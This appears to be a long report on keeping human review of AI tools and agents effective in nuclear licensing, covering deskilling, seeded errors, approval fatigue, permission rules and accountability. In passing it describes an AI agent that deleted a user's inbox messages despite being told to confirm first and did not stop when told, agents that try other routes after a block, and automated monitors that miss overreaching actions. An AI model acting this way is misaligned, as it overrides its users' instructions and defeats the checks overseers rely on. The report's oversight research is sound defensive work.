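1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over is often harder than the original job, because something unusual has gone wrong.
3. People get better at a job by doing it, and their skills decline when they stop.
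4. A good automatic system rarely fails, so the supervisor gets the least practice where the machine works best.

She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the first people to supervise a new system had learned the job by hand, and that designers could not expect later generations to have the same skills.

If a designer installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator monitoring it may be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right. In licensing, this applies most clearly to judgements that depend on long experience. A reviewer who had only approved a tool's findings might not know enough about spent fuel to question a list of radionuclides.

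Bainbridge wrote about industrial processes, where operators must sometimes act quickly and by hand. A licensing reviewer has time to consult a textbook or a colleague, so losing some skill may matter less. But she will consult them only if she suspects a problem, and she may need the lost skill to suspect one.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system for marking suspected growths. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma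 (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer.

| Period and method | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

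The result is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, but the study did not assign doctors or periods at random. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. One reason, which Budzyń and colleagues describe themselves, is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

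The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex would not necessarily correct for this, especially since the reason for referral was unknown for over a third of patients. The doctors may also have hurried. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths.

The detection rate in examinations with AI, 25.3 per cent, raises a further doubt because it was lower than expected. An earlier trial found that the same system increased detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms. That increase would raise the original rate of 28.4 per cent to about 34 per cent, but it would raise the later unaided rate of 22.4 per cent to about 27 per cent, which is much closer to the actual result. Something had therefore probably lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Doctors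 searching less carefully would produce this pattern, but so would patients having fewer adenomas.

The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 male doctors, a drop that chance could easily explain in the men's case. Centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, did not change.

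Even if the AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like, but they could have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If the doctors lost the habit of searching rather than the skill, the decline may be easier to reverse.

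*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy. The Polish study is good enough evidence for a regulator to monitor unaided performance from the start, but it can't show how large a decline to expect.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault placed among real cases to keep reviewers alert or to test them. Many countries require a version of this in airport baggage screening, called threat image projection:

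1. Software inserts a picture of a gun, an explosive or another threat into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag.
2. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was fictitious.
3. The system records how many of these threats each screener finds. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. The detection result matters more, but airports that adopt the system may differ from others in staffing or training. Performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works now.

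Becker and colleagues ran four laboratory experiments on how seeding works. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T on one screen in ten. Adding screens with known answers, followed by feedback, increased the proportion of real Ts that students found. The method worked about equally well whether the extra screens were scattered through the session or grouped in the middle.

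The second experiment, in which 160 students looked for either a T or an O, showed a serious limitation. When every seeded target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why. Students found 76 per cent of real targets with seeding and 68 per cent without it. But when there was no target, they still inspected only about 17 of the 24 items before giving up. Seeding had mainly led them to look first at items that resembled the letter seeded most often. In the other three experiments, students took longer with seeding to conclude that nothing was there, so it may also make people more persistent in some tasks.

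In the fourth experiment, seeding helped even without feedback, but only for the letter that appeared in most of the seeded screens. With feedback, students also became slightly better at finding the less common letter.

For licensing, this suggests that seeding outdated drawings would make reviewers better at spotting outdated drawings but might not help them notice radionuclides missing from a list. An agency would need to seed many kinds of fault, including omissions, but could seed only the kinds someone had already thought of. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples from one category, such as weapons, could help people find other items in that category. Varied examples might also help document reviewers find other faults if they learned to look for inconsistencies in general, but this needs testing.

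Chen and Howe got less encouraging results in two small experiments that simulated breast screening. They compared having two people read each image with having one person read it among many seeded images, keeping the workload the same. Seeding raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent, and the participants knew why. In the second experiment, which used tumour-like shapes, seeding increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. But the comparison was demanding, because one reader with seeded images had to outperform two readers.

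*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven ways to reduce the rare-target effect, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

If seeding only makes people readier to report a problem, it may not be worthwhile in licensing. Suppose seeding gave the first hypothetical reviewer the lower criterion of the second, and her errors were independent of the tool's. Among the 363 unflagged requirements, she would find an average of 0.2 more failures per application and raise about 36 more needless questions, or roughly 180 for each extra failure. Seeding would be much more useful if it also improved her sensitivity. Bursts of frequent targets had that effect in two studies that Chen and Howe cite, one of baggage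 screeners and the other of staff who check cervical samples for cancer.

To raise the share of faults among the unflagged requirements to 5 per cent, the agency would also need someone who knew the subject to write 17 seeded errors. At half an hour per check, the reviewer would spend more than eight hours checking them.

Seeded errors are safest in the tool's output, for example as an extra "met" finding that the evidence plainly contradicts, because altering the applicant's documents could corrupt the official record. The system would also have to reveal each seeded error before the reviewer sent a question or signed an evaluation, as the airport system reveals a fake threat when a screener reports it.

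### Returning tasks to people

Adaptive automation shifts work between the person and the machine during a task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in 1996 as a remedy for complacency. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. Midway through the second of three half-hour sessions, some participants took over the gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they detected significantly more automation failures than participants who had never taken over.

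This finding is more useful than a general one that practice helps, because the study measured how well people monitored the automation once it was working again. But the study used a 90-minute laboratory task in which people watched gauges rather than judged arguments. It doesn't show whether ten minutes of manual work would have any effect a week later.

In *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed research on the subject for the NRC. They found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise and recover from the automation's failures, though the research on this was limited. They found few guidelines for designing such systems.

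Their definition includes changes in automation triggered by poor performance and by high workload, and these triggers could conflict in a licensing office. A reviewer who falls behind schedule has a high workload, which is a reason to automate more of her work. But if she is also approving findings without reading them, she needs to do more of the work herself. An agency that adjusted automation to workload alone might therefore give the most help to reviewers who already relied on it too much.

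A review tool could instead withhold its findings on a random tenth of the requirements. In the invented case, the reviewer would judge 40 of the 400 on her own, which would take 20 hours at half an hour each. She should know which ones before she starts. O'Hara and Higgins report that adaptive systems work better when they follow the same etiquette as human crew members, and a good colleague would tell her which parts of the work they had left undone.

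### Limits on volume and session length

Limiting how much and how long people review is an obvious response to falling attention, but the evidence is of little help in setting those limits. The half-hour and 20-minute figures come from people watching for easily missed events. A rule that reviewers must stop reading after 20 minutes would interrupt the sustained arguments they need to follow.

Session length is only part of the problem. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people watching simulated security cameras for two hours missed about 45 per cent of threats when there were two, but 25 per cent when there were 25. Many of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. Both groups watched for the same time, so the difference had more to do with how often threats appeared.

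Extra time does not guarantee a better search either. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets, including a delay before they could answer and live feedback about which parts of the display they had not looked at. A minimum reading time for each requirement would probably fail too, because a reviewer can leave a page open without thinking about it.

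The case for limiting volume is stronger, since it rests partly on arithmetic. At half an hour each, checking 363 unflagged requirements takes about 182 hours, or more than four and a half weeks of full-time work. If the schedule allows two weeks, even an attentive reviewer will have to skip more than half of them or read them all too quickly. An agency could set the limit by dividing the time available by the time a proper check takes. If there are more requirements than the limit allows, the agency can add reviewers, extend the schedule or decide openly which requirements nobody will check.

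### Regular unaided review

Stein's proposal that staff regularly carry out some reviews without AI is the most direct response to Bainbridge, but the colonoscopy study is hard to use as evidence for it. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still performed nearly half of the examinations without it. If the AI caused the decline, this regular unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. If something else did, the study provides little evidence about skill loss.

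Feedback might make the practice more effective. A doctor who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out, so she may repeat the same incomplete search. A licensing reviewer who finished a section unaided could compare her findings with a colleague's, or with the tool's once her own were final. This resembles recording a judgement before seeing the tool's output, but the aim is to learn from the differences, so the section could come from an old application whose faults are already known.

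Unaided work is probably more important for new staff than for experienced ones, because a newcomer who starts with the tool may never acquire the skill that an experienced reviewer only needs to keep. Old applications would suit newcomers well, because mistakes on them would not endanger anyone. An agency could also see from the results how many of its staff could still do the work if it had to switch the tool off.

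### Making oversight meaningful

A different approach is to make the work more satisfying, on the theory that motivated people check more carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology checked marks an AI had given to student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed interfaces on paper.

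Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for undeserved marks using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses, to focus on borderline cases, or to pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Looking for known weaknesses would probably find more errors than checking at random. Choosing enjoyable tests might make the work more pleasant but miss errors in the other tests.

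Workshop participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, a model in which good work is stimulating, allows mastery and autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. The twelve design considerations they produced are sensible, but the workshops did not test whether following them would help anyone catch more errors.

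In a later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors doing real oversight work. For three months, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, each giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors mostly found the work tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way, but they disliked its repetitiveness, their lack of contact with students and fellow tutors, and not knowing whether their feedback had any effect.

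The researchers then changed the interface in six ways, with mixed success. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, and they found the work more stimulating. A feature for sharing conversations with other tutors gave them a sense of community. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. The assistant was updated only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before exposing students to changes based on it. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't compensate for a missing link between an overseer's work and its results.

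All of this evidence is about how the tutors experienced the work. The study relied on discussions, observation and questionnaires, and eight people were too few for statistical tests. It can't show whether the tutors found more bad answers with the new interface. The filter could have lowered detection if tutors had used it to skip dull conversations that contained bad answers.

The most useful lesson for licensing is probably to tell reviewers what came of their questions. A reviewer who questions the layout in section 5.3 should hear whether the applicant recalculated the dose and whether anyone corrected the tool. She may then find the work more worthwhile, and she would learn which of her doubts were justified.

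## Approving the actions of AI agents

A reviewer can reopen a finding she accepted too quickly, but she can't take back a question an AI agent has already sent to the applicant. The NRC planned to pilot agents in 2026, but most of the evidence on supervising them comes from programming, where agents edit files and run commands on people's computers.

### Consent and exception

Two arrangements in the NRC's control-room guidelines also fit AI agents. In operation by consent, the machine waits for a person's approval, and in operation by exception, it acts unless a person stops it. In the NRC's version of operation by exception, the automation also pauses when something unexpected happens, and operators still approve critical decisions.

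The NRC's example is starting up a reactor. With operation by consent, the automation completes one sequence and stops so the operator can verify the result and authorise the next sequence. With operation by exception, the automation verifies each sequence itself, continues to the next, and notifies the operator only if something unexpected happens.

Operation by consent requires frequent judgements. At each stop, the operator has to know what the automation has done, what remains, whether conditions are right to continue, and what would happen if they went back or skipped a step. Under guidelines 9.5.2-1 to 9.5.2-3, designers should display all of this information.

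Operation by exception interrupts the operator less often, but when it does, she has to make sense of a process she may not have been following. Under guidelines 9.5.3-1 and 9.5.3-2, the display should identify what the automation encountered, the information she needs to evaluate it, and her options. Even if she can stop the automation and take over, she may first have to notice a problem it missed.

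A coding agent operates by consent if it shows a command and waits for a "yes", and by exception if it keeps editing and running code until the programmer interrupts. A licensing agent that drafted questions for the applicant could work either way.

Operation by exception is riskier with an agent than with a reactor start-up. Engineers define the start-up sequences in advance, so the automation can detect departures from them. An agent chooses its steps as it works, and if it has misunderstood the task, it may not recognize anything as unexpected.

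Operation by consent works only if software outside the agent enforces it. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### How many approvals a person can judge

Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, and each takes 20 actions an hour, for a total of 1,000. If a tenth of those actions need approval and each takes two minutes to judge, reviewers have 200 minutes of work every hour. That would occupy more than three people working without breaks. One person handling all the requests would have 36 seconds for each.

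Even one person with a manageable load can become a bottleneck. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time to judge, the average wait before she starts on a request is

W = ρs / [2(1 - ρ)]

where s is the time per request and ρ is the share of her time that requests fill. Ten of these agents would fill two-thirds of her time and wait an average of two minutes. Fourteen would fill 93 per cent of it and wait 14 minutes. She could shorten the queue by judging faster, which gives her a reason to approve requests without reading them properly.

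Some users switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic has published figures on how often users approve requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rate of 93 per cent, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives 97 per cent. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests for individual actions.

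A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 1 per cent are dangerous. A reviewer who stops 90 per cent of the dangerous requests and refuses 2.1 per cent of the harmless ones would approve 97 per cent overall, as would a reviewer who stops only 10 per cent of the dangerous requests and refuses 2.9 per cent of the harmless ones. The gap between plans and actions is also ambiguous, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach.

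Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

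This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it comes from a company promoting an automatic alternative. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the drop but not the only possible one, since those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest workers. The results include the testers' hit rate but not how many harmless requests they refused, so their sensitivity is unknown.

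Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

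The 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unexamined approvals than the other developers for six of seven types of action. These are self-reports, and people in such jobs might be more candid, but the results don't support the idea that high stakes alone make people read the prompts.

### Scrutiny during a coding session

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's finished work is wrong. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a visible defect that failed an automatic check in another, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the third. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

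The researchers recorded participants' messages, tests, edits, gaze and heart activity, and asked them after each task how confident and thorough they had been. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What participants did about the silent defect | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
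|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Most participants did some checking, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

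Participants saw their first-round results before the second round. They then checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they were more likely to recognise what they had found. This suggests that people can improve with feedback, although practice and learning to expect traps may also explain the improvement.

Participants also seemed to check the agent's work more closely just after it had visibly failed. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This pattern is tentative, since only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants also fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39 per cent) as after one (40 per cent).

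People who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, though some of the difference may be the time the repair took. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

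In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. The steps in their argument have different kinds of support.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Testing can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so people must supervise it as it works | Reasoning, along with reported incidents |
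| Supervision requires attention, judgement and knowledge of the task | Long-standing research on automation |
| Extended use of automation weakens these abilities | Data, but mostly from other kinds of automation and AI use |
| Weakened supervisors approve actions without examining them properly | Interviews, self-reports and studies of overreliance |
| Developers train agents on these approvals, so the agents produce work that is easier to approve and harder to judge | Conjecture, which the paper calls a "potential" feedback loop |

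Of the steps in the argument that rest on data, the step from using AI to supervising it is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not measure how well they supervised agents. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, so it looks more like fatigue or habit than lost skill. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

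The feedback loop is plausible, since people preferred models that flattered them in research cited by Mitchell and colleagues. But showing that it occurs would require evidence that agents trained on careless approvals become harder to supervise.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while following a plan in progress. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. These are reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but not proof that it will fail. The improvement in the second round of the coding experiment is modest evidence that people can adapt.

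### Approval by consequence and reversibility

An organisation can reduce the number of approval prompts by prompting only when an action would have serious effects or be hard to undo. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that works this way. Its agents may read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or submit a workflow. The system guards other files partly because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings.

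For a licensing agent, the rules might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public section of the application | There is nothing to undo | Proceed |
| Edit a draft in the reviewer's folder | Yes, if the system keeps old versions | Proceed and keep a record |
| Delete a shared working file | Only from a backup | Move it to a recoverable folder instead |
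| Send proprietary text to an outside service | No | Never |
| Send a question to the applicant | No | Ask each time |

This approach fails when a rule puts an action in the wrong category. For instance, reading a file doesn't change anything, but it may expose a password or private data. Yan had a language model sort software tools by consequence, and found that a "never" rule would have let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.

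People may also avoid deciding in advance which actions to allow. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. One group approved every action individually. Another saw only the actions a model referred to them. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

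The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on every action individually. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in that group, after statistical adjustment, yet they felt just as much in control.

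Participants who had set rules may have felt protected and read the prompts less carefully, but the experiment can't establish why they approved more. It was also a short simulation with nothing at stake, and some approvals may have been sensible. For example, calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as excessive, although most participants in every group allowed it. For licensing, it would be safer for an agency to set firm rules for the clearest cases than to leave every reviewer to choose "ask".

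### Reviewing plans and groups of actions

In plan review, the agent lists its intended steps and a person approves the list before the agent starts. She can catch a misunderstanding early and doesn't have to respond to a prompt for every step. Some developers already work this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies planning with the agent as one of four kinds of oversight among 17 experienced developers.

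After a reviewer approves a plan, the agent may depart from it or do something harmful within a step that sounded routine. "Update the list of open questions" could mean adding one entry or replacing the whole file. Mitchell and colleagues report that developers sometimes treat a plan as a faithful guide to what an agent will do. Software could compare each action with the approved plan and request approval again when they differ, but this would require a more precise plan than one written only for people to read.

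Grouping approvals lets the reviewer judge related actions together after the agent has completed a piece of work. If judging five related actions took six minutes together instead of ten minutes separately, reviewing the 100 hourly requests in the earlier example would take 120 minutes instead of 200.

A harmful action is easy to miss in a large group of actions, and a single "approve all" button makes it hard to refuse just that one. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, a group of 20 has about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one harmful action, assuming the chances are independent. More than half of the developers in Wu's survey found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files. Grouping also works only for actions that the agent can prepare without carrying them out, or that someone can easily reverse.

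Smaller groups may be a reasonable compromise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it all at the end. A licensing agent might group its questions by section, with a separate choice for each question.

### Stating what will change

A prompt that shows only a command may do little to help even an attentive reader. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of its 290 reports. A better prompt would show which files will change, where any data will go, and whether the user can undo the result.

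A licensing agent's approval prompt might read: "Send question 14 to the applicant, asking which layout revision the dose calculation uses. You can't recall it after sending." Beside this prompt, the screen should show the full question and the reviewer's original instruction, so that she can check what the action would do and whether she asked for it.

The description of an action in an approval prompt can be wrong, and a misleading description may be worse than a command that nobody understands. If the agent writes the description, the same misunderstanding could affect both the description and the action. Anthropic's automatic screening doesn't see the agent's own messages, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. For the same reason, ordinary software should generate the factual parts of a prompt, such as the recipient and the list of files, wherever it can.

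Plain descriptions aren't enough to stop reviewers from approving excessive actions, either. Everyone in Yan's experiment saw plain descriptions, and even the group that judged each action individually approved 40 per cent of the excessive ones.

The options on the screen also need to make clear what a decision covers. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend separating refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused one command for deleting a file might try another. They also caution against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue. An "always allow" button offered after the tenth approval could lead a tired reviewer to set a permanent rule.

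### Automatic screening

Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a model instead of a person to approve actions. Reads and edits within the project proceed automatically, while the model checks riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the screening wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, doesn't authorise every drastic way of doing it.

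Suppose the 50 agents in the example take 1,000 actions an hour, one of which is dangerous. At these rates, screening would block about four harmless actions an hour and catch the dangerous one 83 per cent of the time. A person who checked every block would have about ten minutes of work an hour instead of 200. But about once every six hours, a dangerous action would get through without a prompt to alert her.

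If people click through routine prompts, having them approve every action as well might catch few of the dangerous commands that screening misses. In the test with 1,053 paid testers, screening blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers refused six of those 116, or about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that screening had blocked. Six is a very small number to draw conclusions from, and a less hurried reviewer with few prompts to answer would probably do better.

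Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The equivalent in licensing would be to require a named reviewer's approval for a small set of actions, such as sending a question to the applicant or recording a finding on worker doses, regardless of the screening result.

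## Responsibility and the measurement of review quality

An agency that requires a named reviewer to approve a finding hopes that putting her name on it will make her more careful. Her name can stand for responsibility, which is a duty set in advance, such as checking every finding on worker doses. It can also stand for accountability, which Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes as being ready to explain one's actions to someone else. A signature records the duty, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will ask the reviewer to explain her approval.

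### Experiments on accountability

Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had already found less bias among people who felt accountable for these two things. Neither result suggests that holding reviewers accountable for their speed would help.

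Accountability may matter most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat search with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Only students who were not accountable made more errors with the worse aid.

The effect was less clear among professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some of their 25 airline pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experimenters' instructions may have had little effect because professional pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can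 make them, and 25 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

By 2019, Wilkins had found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, and an authority figure had been present in the earlier research. He had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and no authority figure, and told half of them they would be interviewed afterwards. Expecting an interview changed how many resources people shared and both partners' individual scores, but did not significantly change the combined score.

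Wilkins also cites a review of accountability research, which found that accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves but didn't know to whom. A licensing reviewer usually knows that her manager will read the evaluation and wants it by the milestone date. She might think more independently if a randomly chosen colleague were going to question her.

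A licensing reviewer could answer to a colleague for how she reached a finding or for whether it was right. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that, in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their reasoning, and that the gap grew over time. Answering for reasoning did help people share knowledge. Unlike forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, a licensing reviewer may never find out. To make her answer for results, an agency would have to use seeded errors or have someone else re-examine her findings.

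### Sign-off screens and speed

Sign-off screens often have a box labelled "I have reviewed this finding", but there is little reason to expect it to make reviews more careful. In Skitka's experiment on the "Verify" prompt, some students also learned in training that they must verify every instruction. They still followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 that students with ordinary training followed.

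Reminding people of their responsibility also had little visible effect in *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), a study in which participants used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. The table shows how much participants used one set of detailed pages during the first task.

| Instruction | Time on detailed pages | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| None (28 people) | 48 seconds | 12.5 |
| Reminder that they were responsible (32) | 55 seconds | 14.5 |
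| Information that the system made errors (33) | 74 seconds | 22.1 |

People within each group differed by more than most of these gaps, so the seven extra seconds could easily be due to chance. The information about errors looks more useful, but people who received it spent less time on another part of the dashboard.

A better approach would be to tell the reviewer at the start that a colleague will ask her to explain ten of the 400 findings, chosen at random. If she accepted 100 findings without reading the evidence, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that the ten included at least one of them. The conversations might take two or three hours, far less than a second full review.

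The buttons matter too. Many screens require a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting it, which makes accepting easier and perhaps safer for the reviewer's career. Suppose her managers would blame her three times as heavily for a mistake she made by overruling the tool as for one she made by following it. If p is the chance that the tool is wrong, overruling it carries less expected blame only if

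p > 3 × (1 - p)

which means p must exceed 75 per cent. She would have good reason to keep quiet about a doubt she was 70 per cent sure of. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would remove part of this imbalance, provided she can't paste in the tool's own rationale.

Rewarding speed would undo much of this. A reviewer who checks the 363 unflagged requirements at half an hour each needs 182 hours, while one who accepts them at a minute each needs six. A manager who counted completed findings per day would rate the faster reviewer thirty times as productive. The only other difference would be two failures that the faster reviewer missed without anyone knowing.

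*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people judging whether two photographs showed the same face relied more on an automated face recognition system when they had less time. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell between their first and final answers by 31 per cent under low time pressure, 45 per cent under medium pressure and 44 per cent under high pressure. These differences were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level of pressure. Time pressure may have made wrong advice more harmful, but most people failed to correct the system even when they had more time.

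### Blame for a system she could not check

Naming a reviewer can also be unfair. If a failure gets through, investigators will find her name beside the finding, but they may have more trouble identifying the vendor who built the tool and the manager who set the schedule. They may also overestimate how much she could have done, because they now know which of the 400 findings was wrong.

If the reviewer had only two weeks for the 363 unflagged requirements, she would have to leave 203 of them unchecked, and there is about an 81 per cent chance that these would include at least one of the two failures the tool missed. If the agency makes her sign for all 400 findings, it is asking her to vouch for 203 that it gave her no time to check.

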